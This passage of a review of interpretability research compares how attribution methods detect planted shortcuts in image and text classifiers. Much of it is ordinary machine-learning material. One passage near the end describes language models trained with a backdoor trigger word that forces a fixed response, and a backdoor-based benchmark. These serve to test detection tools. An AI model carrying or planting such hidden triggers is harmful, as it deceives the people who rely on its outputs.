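| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients (gradients summed from a blank image to the real one) | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The paper concludes overall that participants failed to identify defective models from heatmaps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. That fits the other faults the study tested, which produced visibly wrong labels, but it seems too harsh for the planted backgrounds. Ratings fell by more than 1.5 points with two of the three methods, and most participants explained that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. The odd backgrounds alone may have raised suspicion, but then ratings should have fallen with integrated gradients too. Still, some participants recommended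 the faulty model, and Adebayo and other colleagues returned to the question in 2022 with a blinded study and a score for reliance on spurious cues.

### Why the animal may also be a right answer

The 97% score on empty backgrounds shows that the background is enough for the network to give the right answer, but not that the network ignores the animal. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it had high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone and both together. A heatmap that highlights the dog could therefore be correct, but it would count as wrong under Adebayo and colleagues' answer key.

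Even the boundary between animal and background is unclear. Cutting a dog out of a picture of a bamboo forest leaves a dog-shaped hole. A heatmap that covers the forest up to the edge of the hole might mean that the network uses the forest, or that it uses the dog's shape.

Zhou and colleagues make similar objections to BAM. A scene model could ignore a dog that predicts the scene, because the scene itself is just as informative. And when Yang and Kim removed part of an image, the model's errors might have come from how unfamiliar the edited image looked. Both are possible, but BAM's results are partial evidence against them. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 19 points in the model for which it was most informative, so that model did not ignore it. The object model scored 93.1% on grey backgrounds, so plain grey does not necessarily confuse a network.

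### Making the cue necessary

To force a model to use the cue, Zhou and colleagues make everything else in the image less informative. Suppose the task is to tell two species of bird apart and the cue is a watermark. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each image, keep the original label with probability *r* and switch it to the other species otherwise. The choice is random and does not depend on the image.
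2. Add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive (one of the two species) and to no others.
3. Train a model on the new images and labels, and test it on images that have gone through the same procedure.

Consider a classifier that ignores the watermark and agrees with the original labels on a share *a* of the images. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

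The first term covers images that kept their label, and the second those that switched. The formula is linear in *a*, so its maximum is at one end. Its value is *r* if the classifier always agrees with the original labels and 1 − *r* if it always disagrees. Without the watermark, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above max(*r*, 1 − *r*), however well it recognises birds. The watermark always identifies the new label, so a classifier that uses it can reach 100%. An expected accuracy above the limit therefore proves that the model uses the cue.

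A real test set is finite, so a model could beat the limit by luck. Zhou and colleagues tested on 200 images for each pair of species. With *r* = 0.5, the labels are pure coin tosses with respect to the birds, and a model that ignores the watermark should get about 100 images right. The chance that it gets *k* or more right is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P(k or more right) = Σ C(200, n) × 0.5²⁰⁰, summed from n = k to 200

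| Images right | Accuracy | Chance without using the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 55% | about 0.09 |
| 120 | 60% | about 0.003 |
| 190 | 95% | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

A score of 60% would be strong evidence that the model uses the watermark, but not that it does so often. A model that used the watermark for a fifth of its answers and guessed the rest would score 60%. To score 95%, it would have to use the watermark for about nine answers in ten. For the heatmap test with random labels, Zhou and colleagues therefore used only models with more than 95% accuracy, and expected nearly all the attribution to fall on the cue.

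### Keeping some of the original task

With random labels, learning about birds does not help the model predict the label. A higher *r* keeps part of the original task, but then the watermark should no longer get all the credit. To set a minimum for its share, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a result among contributors by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join.

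Take *r* = 0.7 and a model with perfect accuracy. There are two contributors, the watermark region and the rest of the image, and two orders:

- If the watermark comes first, accuracy rises from 50% (guessing) to 100%, so the watermark adds 0.5.
- If the rest of the image comes first, accuracy can reach at most 70%. The watermark then raises it to 100%, adding at least 0.3.

The watermark's average contribution is at least (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4. The two contributions together must add up to the full rise from 50% to 100%, which is 0.5. The watermark's share is therefore at least 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For a model with accuracy *p*, the general formula is

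cue's share ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

At 95% accuracy and *r* = 0.7, the minimum falls slightly, to about 0.78.

This ground truth is less secure than the one for random labels. Zhou and colleagues note that there is no standard definition of the correct attribution when both parts of the image are informative. A tool that falls short of 0.8 may be measuring something else, such as sensitivity to small changes. The formula also depends on what information the pixels contain, not only on how the model uses them. Under the paper's definitions, the watermark gets at least half the attribution at *r* = 1, where every label is the original one, even if the model recognises every bird perfectly and never uses the watermark. The bound is therefore useful only where the model's accuracy has already proved that it relies on the cue.

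### When a missing cue is the evidence

A model can also use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, a model could check only the top edge and answer "negative" whenever it finds nothing there. For a negative image, the correct heatmap would highlight the empty strip at the top, but a scorer who accepts only the visible watermark at the bottom would count this as a false alarm.

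Zhou and colleagues avoid this by accepting attribution anywhere the cue for any class could have been. In this example, the accepted region includes both edges in every image. If only positive images have a watermark, the area where it could have appeared still counts in negative images. The larger region also solves the problem of the dog-shaped hole, because nothing outside the region can reveal which cue the researchers added.

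This makes the test less precise. A heatmap gets a perfect score if it highlights the right region, even if the model used only one letter of the watermark and the tool highlighted a different letter.

### How the tools did when the cue was certain

For their image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected new photographs of birds and used five kinds of cue: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark. They trained 100 networks with random labels. Only 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, although the cue was the only useful thing to learn.

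A heatmap's score is the share of its total attribution, ignoring sign, that falls in the accepted region. On these models, a perfect heatmap would score close to 100%, and random noise would score about the region's share of the image. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for individual pixels, scored best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, roughly halfway between noise and a perfect result. None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%.

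The results also varied with the type of cue. Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied on the cue more, and SHAP's score for watermarks rose as it should. For most other combinations of method and cue, the trend was weak or noisy. SHAP also did better on watermarks in larger type, but people most need help with cues they would otherwise overlook.

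When Zhou and colleagues raised *r* from 0.5 to 1, SHAP attributed less to watermarks, as the Shapley argument predicts. Its attribution to the other cues did not fall, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

They also applied the procedure to beer reviews. They randomly labeled each review positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Their models labeled over 97% of reviews correctly and, because the labels were random, must have used the articles to do so. The first tool they tested was attention, the set of weights with which a network combines its representations of the words. Some researchers read these weights as importance scores. In one model, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%,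 far below the 100% expected if attention identified the words the models relied on.

This failure may arise partly because an earlier layer in these models had already mixed information from neighbouring words before attention was applied. The representation of "beer" could therefore have encoded that the word before it was "the". The articles would then still cause the answer, but the attention weights could be high on other words. Attention would remain an unreliable guide to which words matter, though the weights may correctly describe a later step in the computation.

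In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The articles in the other half were also all "a" or all "the", but the choice was random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6%. Results varied greatly between runs, so a single convincing picture of attention weights is poor evidence.

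Rationale models did better. In these models, one part selects words from the text and another classifies the text using only those words. Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by a smoother approximation. With the simple cue, both selected the articles almost perfectly at nearly every selection rate. The exception was that the second kind, at its lowest rate, tended to pick the first few words of a review, though it still included some articles. In the harder version, both kinds selected almost only articles, but they included useless ones and missed some useful ones, especially the kind trained by reinforcement learning. A reader would correctly learn that articles matter, but might be misled about which ones.

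### Setting the weights by hand

Even when a model is known to use a region, it may be unclear what it uses there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that no designed dataset can settle this, because different models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. To illustrate, they trained a network on two images, one per class, each with a shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when it was shown only the edge shapes but fell to 50% when it was shown only the central ones, so it was not using the central shapes, which were half of the intended answer.

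Randomising the labels, as Zhou and colleagues do, guarantees that an accurate model uses the cue region, which is all the score requires. It cannot show which pixels in the region matter. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right to count this method among those that cannot guarantee what a network uses.

*AttributionLab* removes this uncertainty by doing without training. Zhang and colleagues choose every weight of a 17-layer network that finds the most common colour among the patches in an image. The network first checks whether a pixel's red, green and blue values match a target colour. It does this with ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number *x*, the expression

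ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for *i* = *N* from the result for *i* = *N* − 1 leaves 1 only when *x* is exactly *N*. The network runs this check on all three colour values, adds the results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again, which gives 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in the patches therefore affects the output, and all of them matter equally.

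An attribution method passes if its heatmap agrees with this answer well enough to reach an F1 score of 0.5. Several results depended on settings that users might consider minor:

- Integrated gradients failed with black as its blank starting image, but passed with the true background, a very dark grey.
- LIME, which estimates the importance of whole patches of an image by hiding them, passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into patches.
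- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often could not tell whether they counted for or against the answer.

Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as more informative than a pass. If a method is supposed to work on any network of a given type, a single failure refutes that claim. But passing on one artificial network does not show that the method works on others, and they acknowledge that this one does not fully resemble a trained network.

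### What certainty costs

The more certain the ground truth, the less the model resembles one that people would want to examine. In Yang and Kim's models, the cue competes with real scenery, but nobody knows exactly how much attribution it should get. With random labels, the correct attribution is clear, but the model has learned to detect a stripe or a watermark and nothing useful about birds. A real artifact such as negation is usually one imperfect cue among many, in a model that has also learned much of its task. An attribution method that finds a lone watermark might miss negation in such a model.

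The usual defence of artificial tests is that they are easier, and Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This often seems right, but there are exceptions. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-built networks with trained ones on the same small tasks. Methods generally did worse on the trained networks, partly because those had not learned the tasks perfectly. But on a task where one input cancels another, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that their hand-built design reduces the gradients to zero where the inputs cancel, while a trained network spreads the calculation over many neurons. A failure on a hand-built network may therefore reflect its unusual construction.

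Lee and colleagues also show how much the strength of a planted cue can affect a tool's score. They trained two versions of a small Llama language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. One version obeyed the trigger more reliably but lost more of its ability on other tasks. Each score below is the share of attribution that fell on the trigger word.

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
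|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Sampling Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so results on the more artificial model showed which method would be best on the other model, but they were a very poor guide to how well any method would do there. Some of the low scores in the first column may be correct, because a model that responds to its trigger less reliably may rely on it less.

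One compromise is to teach a model its normal task and add a backdoor, a trigger pattern that overrides its usual answer. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach for images. The model still has to recognise ordinary objects, and researchers can confirm that it relies on the trigger by adding the trigger to an image and watching the answer change. However, a backdoor that controls the answer almost completely is a much stronger cue than most natural artifacts.

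Researchers can also plant a rule for a language model, but the model may not follow it. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), models with at least 4 billion parameters followed 88.4% to 96.5% of the planted rules, and the benchmark scores attribution methods only on cases where the model followed the rule. Bastings and colleagues' protocol for text classifiers, summarised in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), also checks that the model uses the planted words before scoring any tool.

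Zhou and colleagues recommend using even the most artificial designs to test a tool before examining a real model. Developers would train a separate model that is certain to use a known cue, then check whether the tool finds it. The more closely this trial model matches the real one in architecture, data and type of cue, the more informative the result. If the tool misses a cue that determines nearly every answer, developers have little reason to trust it when it finds no such shortcut in the real model.

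## Which methods find artifacts in text classifiers?

When a BERT classifier relies on a planted word, one of the simplest attribution methods is best at finding it. This method measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. The result does not hold for every kind of network, and methods that score single words cannot show that a model relies on a relation such as word overlap. To detect such relations, researchers have turned to ranking training examples, but the evidence for this approach is weaker so far.

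### Four ways to score a word

A text classifier first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i and f the model's score for the class it predicted. This score is the logit, which a final step converts into a probability. The gradient gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ has one entry for each dimension of the embedding (768 in the usual BERT) and gives the rate at which f changes along that dimension. A heatmap needs one number per token, and three common methods obtain it from the gradient in different ways:

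- The gradient norm is the length of the gradient:

  sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

  It is never negative, so it can show that a token matters but not which class the token favours.

- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

  sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

  A negative score marks a token as evidence against the prediction.

- Integrated gradients averages the gradient at m points on a straight line from a baseline text b, which stands for missing information, to the real text x:

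  sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed from k = 1 to m

The averaging addresses a weakness of plain gradients. When a model is already highly confident in its prediction, a small change to any word may barely affect the output, even if that word is the reason for the high confidence.

LIME hides random subsets of the words, records the model's prediction for each altered copy, and fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which words were present. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Because LIME uses no gradients, it works on a model whose internals are unavailable, but it may need thousands of predictions to explain one.

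### A test with planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared these methods on three kinds of planted shortcut, all built from made-up tokens that occur nowhere else in the data:

- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third special token is also in the text.
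- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

In their summary of *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) give an example of the ordered pair. The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the review would keep its positive label.

Bastings and colleagues made these examples by sampling real texts, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the label according to the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model could not rely on one token alone.

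They then ran two checks on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data should get almost everything right, and their lowest accuracy was 99.7%. Models of the same design trained only on the original data should do no better than chance, and all of them scored 50%. These results show that the planted tokens indicate the label and that the models trained on the mixed data use them. Those models' accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

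The checks are less conclusive for a token in context. Every text in the special test set contains the context token, so a model that did not use it could also score 100%. The single tokens scattered through the training data make such a model less likely, but Bastings and colleagues don't report accuracy on texts that contain them. If a method finds only one of the two tokens, the error could be partly in the ground truth.

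Each method received two scores. Precision at k, where k is the number of shortcut tokens, is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens.

The table gives precision on three datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, with IMDB's about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. Each cell lists precision for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

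| Model and method | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
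| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

On BERT, the gradient norm is clearly the best method for two-token shortcuts and about as good as any for single-token ones. On the LSTM, it usually finds only one token of a pair. Gradient times input is the worst method on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds every single-token shortcut and most ordered pairs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information directly past each layer. They did not test this explanation, and all the results come from a single training run.

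An easy shortcut can also make a method look better than it is. On the LSTM, gradient times input has perfect precision when the shortcut is a single token in IMDB, but only 0.35 when it is a token in context.

For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB, LIME often ranks one of the two tokens at the top and the other far down. Precision partly hides this problem, but mean rank shows it. On BERT, LIME has a precision of 0.77, yet a reader would have to go through 97 tokens on average to find both parts of the shortcut. With the gradient norm, both appear within the first two tokens on average.

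### How settings change the order

The same gradient can give a good or a useless heatmap depending on how researchers combine its entries into a single number. If they average the entries instead of taking the gradient's length, precision on BERT falls from 0.99 to about 0.41 for single tokens in SST-2. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average, so a gradient of (3, −3) has a mean of zero even though its length is about 4.2. Adding up the absolute values works as well as taking the length.

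For integrated gradients, the baseline matters most. These are BERT's results on SST-2:

| Baseline | Single token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Padding tokens | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Padding is the best of these baselines for one shortcut and the worst for the other. The table of methods above uses mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, so extra computation does not make up for a poor baseline.

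The choice between logit and probability can also reorder the methods. With logits, integrated gradients scores 0.70 on single tokens in Toxicity, well above gradient times input at 0.41. With probabilities, it drops to 0.28. The other two gradient methods hardly change, and the chain rule explains why. For a probability p, the gradient is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token in a text, so it cannot change how the tokens rank. Integrated gradients, however, adds up gradients from many points between the baseline and the text. Because p differs between these points, the factor gives some of them more weight than others.

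LIME's results also depend on which token replaces a hidden word. On BERT, LIME's precision for the token-in-context artifact in SST-2 was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token.

### What the methods report when there is nothing to find

All the classifiers in this comparison relied on the planted tokens, so the scores don't measure false alarms. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, which left the models nothing to learn. In one dataset, the sequences contained only periods and commas. The models did no better than chance.

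Kamp and colleagues recorded which position each method ranked first and measured how unevenly those positions were spread, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (most uneven). On the periods and commas, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. The plain gradient was the most uneven of the six methods in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

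Some of this may be accurate, because a model that has learned nothing useful can still be more sensitive to its first token. But the methods disagreed about which token mattered most to the same models, so they cannot all have been right.

These findings are compatible with the gradient norm's success on planted words. Bastings and colleagues inserted their tokens at random positions, so a preference for the start of a text would have lowered the gradient norm's score. The gradient norm seems to find a strong cue when there is one, but it still ranks some word highest when the model relies on no particular word.

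### Why word highlights cannot show overlap

HANS, the test set for word overlap in NLI, contains this pair:

- Premise: "The manager was encouraged by the secretary."
- Hypothesis: "The secretary encouraged the manager."

Suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and a tool scores each word by deleting it and checking whether the answer changes. Deleting "secretary", "manager" or "encouraged" from the hypothesis doesn't change the answer, because the remaining words all still appear in the premise. Deleting any of the three from the premise does change it, because the hypothesis then contains a word that the premise lacks. The heatmap therefore highlights only these three words in the premise.

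Each of these scores is correct, but someone reading them would probably conclude that the model had understood who encouraged whom, because a person who understood the sentences would need the same three words. Scores for separate words cannot show that a word in one sentence matches a word in the other, so a better attribution method would not solve this. Bastings and colleagues limited their test to word shortcuts partly for this reason, and Filippova and Ebert add that researchers would have to repeat the test for shortcuts based on overlap or syntax.

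### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Training-example ranking might reveal overlap indirectly. If a model learned the rule from training pairs with many shared words, those pairs should be among the ones that most affected its prediction. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining the model for every example. For a training example z and a test case t, the score is

influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

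L is the loss, which measures the model's error, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training set, and describes how sharply the loss curves.

Giving training example z slightly more weight shifts the model's parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), further where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(t) gives the change in the loss on test case t, computed for the label the model predicted. Reversing the sign gives the formula, so the score is positive when z supports the prediction.

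The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its single lowest point. Neither assumption holds for BERT. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, added a correction to H to make the calculation work, then tested whether the scores were still meaningful. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI examples, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. For each test case, they removed the tenth of the training set that most supported the prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6 points on average, while removing a random tenth made almost no difference. So the scores can identify a large group of examples that affects the prediction, but this experiment does not test the order of the first ten, the examples a person would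 read.

Han and colleagues applied the method to 30 HANS cases, one for each type of sentence. For the case about the manager and the secretary, one of the most supportive training examples pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". This example is on an unrelated topic, but its two phrases share words in a different order, as do the two sentences in the test case.

To measure such patterns, they fitted a curve for each test case that predicts a training example's word overlap from its influence:

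overlap = a + b × influence + c × influence²

If overlap is common among the examples with the most influence in either direction, the curve bends upward and c is positive. If overlap is unrelated to influence, c should be near zero. They did the same for negation, then added "not" to the hypotheses of the entailed HANS cases and repeated the analysis. The average values of c, in thousandths, were:

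| Test cases | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original HANS cases | +3.05 | −1.13 |
| Same cases with a negated hypothesis | +0.53 | +0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model recognises both artifacts and that they compete. The figures also fit a simpler explanation: influential training examples tend to resemble the test case. Every HANS case has complete overlap, so similar training examples will also have high overlap. Likewise, adding "not" to a test case will bring up more examples with negation. The coefficient for overlap was almost the same whether the model answered "entailment" (3.28) or "non-entailment" (3.30), as we would expect if it reflected the input more than the decision. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI cases, it was only 0.65.

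Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. The evidence would have been stronger if the coefficient had been much lower in a comparison model that did not rely on overlap.

They also report that influence functions and word scores agreed on sentiment but not on NLI. The disagreement on NLI may be partly due to the word score they used, gradient times input, which Bastings and colleagues later found to work poorly for BERT.

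### Combining word scores with training examples

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, automated part of the search for what influential training examples have in common. They found these examples using either a version of influence functions or similarity to the test case in the model's internal representation, then scored the words in them.

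The first experiment tested whether interpretability methods could recover a natural artifact. Some IMDB reviews include a rating such as "8/10", which lets a classifier predict the sentiment without using the rest of the text. The experiment used a BERT model trained on 5,000 reviews and tested on 100 that contained a rating. A method succeeded on a review if its top five words included a number from 1 to 10.

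| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Influence alone, all words weighted equally | 0% |
| Gradient alone | 64% |
| Integrated gradients alone | 78% |
| Influence + gradient | 98% |
| Influence + integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similarity + gradient | 84% |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53% |

The highest score, 99%, came from a simple classifier used to find words that separate the most similar training examples from the least similar ones. But the same classifier scored only 48% when it used influence instead of similarity, so combining the two approaches does not always help. The score for the gradient alone may be too low because, according to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the gradient's entries, which is the setting that did badly on BERT.

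Even a method with a success rate near 100% may be wrong about some reviews, because the score counts a rating as a correct find in every review, including any where the model ignored it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested how often the model relied on the ratings by editing them. Removing the rating changed the predicted label in 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with the most misleading one (1 for a positive review, 10 for a negative one) changed the label in 38%. The model probably relies on the rating in more than 38% of the reviews, since a rating can affect its confidence without changing the label.

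For HANS, they examined cases that the model had wrongly labelled as entailment and checked whether the top-scoring word in a retrieved training example appeared in both its premise and its hypothesis. The rate was 71.6% to 80.9% with retrieval by similarity and 37.9% to 39.5% with retrieval by influence, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. Here too, similarity may explain much of the result. In training examples that resemble HANS cases, the premise and hypothesis share many words, so even a word picked at random would often appear in both. Influence with equal weights for all words already reached 32.0%, so the word scores added only 6 to 8 points.

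Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students to identify planted words in film reviews. The students succeeded 3.7% of the time with influential examples alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a combination of influence and gradient. With so few participants, the only clear result is that influential examples alone failed. Most students who had only those examples gave up early.

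### Do the results hold for newer language models?

Later studies have repeated parts of the comparison on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their results support taking the norm rather than the mean and give further reason to distrust integrated gradients, but they do not show that the gradient norm is always best.

The broadest of these studies, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 variants of attribution methods on hate speech detection, using BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models. It swapped words for social groups, such as "black" and "white", and measured the change in the model's prediction. A good method should give these words high scores in the texts where the swap changes the prediction most. On Qwen3-4B, which was prompted without further training, the gradient norm was among the best methods, and methods that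 averaged the entries instead of taking their norm did much worse. On BERT, the best method was occlusion, which removes one word at a time.

The gradient norm separated Qwen's predictions well. In comments about race, swapping the words changed the model's probability by an average of 5.02 points in the higher-scoring half and 0.09 points in the other half. Uncertainty may explain part of this difference. When a prediction is uncertain, the probability responds more to any word, which raises both the gradient and the effect of the swap. Scaling the scores within each text should reduce this problem, but Wang and colleagues found that unscaled scores worked best. The methods were unreliable for choosing the least biased of several models. Measuring the effect of swaps directly worked better and usually took less computation.

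Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a weaker planted cue than Bastings and colleagues did. They inserted the names of particular actors into about 0.3% of the training reviews for a GPT-2 classifier, always in reviews with the same sentiment. These names lowered accuracy on test reviews of the opposite sentiment by 33 points on average. The researchers then compared the scores for a planted name with those for a random name in the same review, which also tests for false alarms. LIME and a new method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method traces the output of selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, back to the input. The researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names, so it may do less well on other cues. They did not test the gradient norm.

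Integrated gradients may have a particular problem with large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) attributes the method's poor results to the path from an all-zero baseline, which passes through inputs unlike any real text. Gradients there are large and dominate the average. This explanation fits the near-zero scores that integrated gradients received on Lee and colleagues' small Llama models.

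Other tests show less about how the methods rank. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) finds that SHAP's scores for planted words in BERT shrink as the shortcut weakens, as they should, but it does not compare SHAP with other methods. *Pando* (2026) plants decision rules that use named fields instead of words in running text.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested training-example ranking more strictly than Han and colleagues did. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test cases that the model trained on all the data got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered as a group. The patterns are legitimate parts of English, not artifacts, but the test has the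 same logic.

For the pattern in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten training sentences that influence functions ranked highest contained the pattern. The best figure was 51% for two other patterns, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, found reflexives perfectly, did as well as the best influence method on one other pattern, and did worse on the rest. Any claim for influence functions therefore needs a comparison with plain word matching, which Han and colleagues did not make.

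Some of the other sentences in the top ten were not mistakes. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". A model might therefore use an artifact that doesn't appear among the most influential examples. In the facts test on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

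The percentages also come from a favourable setting. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version that differed only in the pattern. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. Someone looking for an unknown artifact would not know which contrasting sentence to write.

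## Do image heatmaps show what the model learned?

A heatmap can help researchers find a possible shortcut, but it cannot confirm that the model uses it. In a controlled test published in 2026, five common methods highlighted a watermark in photographs whether or not the model had learned to use it. A highlighted cue is good evidence of a shortcut only if editing the cue changes the model's output, or if the same method highlights the cue less in a comparable model that does not rely on it.

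### The watermark on the horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) popularized heatmaps as a way to find shortcuts. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Pfungst explained the trick in 1911 with a simple intervention. Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because he was reading the questioner's posture.

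Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. The other was a pretrained neural network that they fine-tuned on the same photographs. Both recognised horses well. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output score backward through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The pixel scores R add up to the output:

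Σ Rₚ = f(x)

On some pictures of horses, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner. That corner contained a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

When the researchers then cut the tag out of the images, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened greatly and the network's was almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

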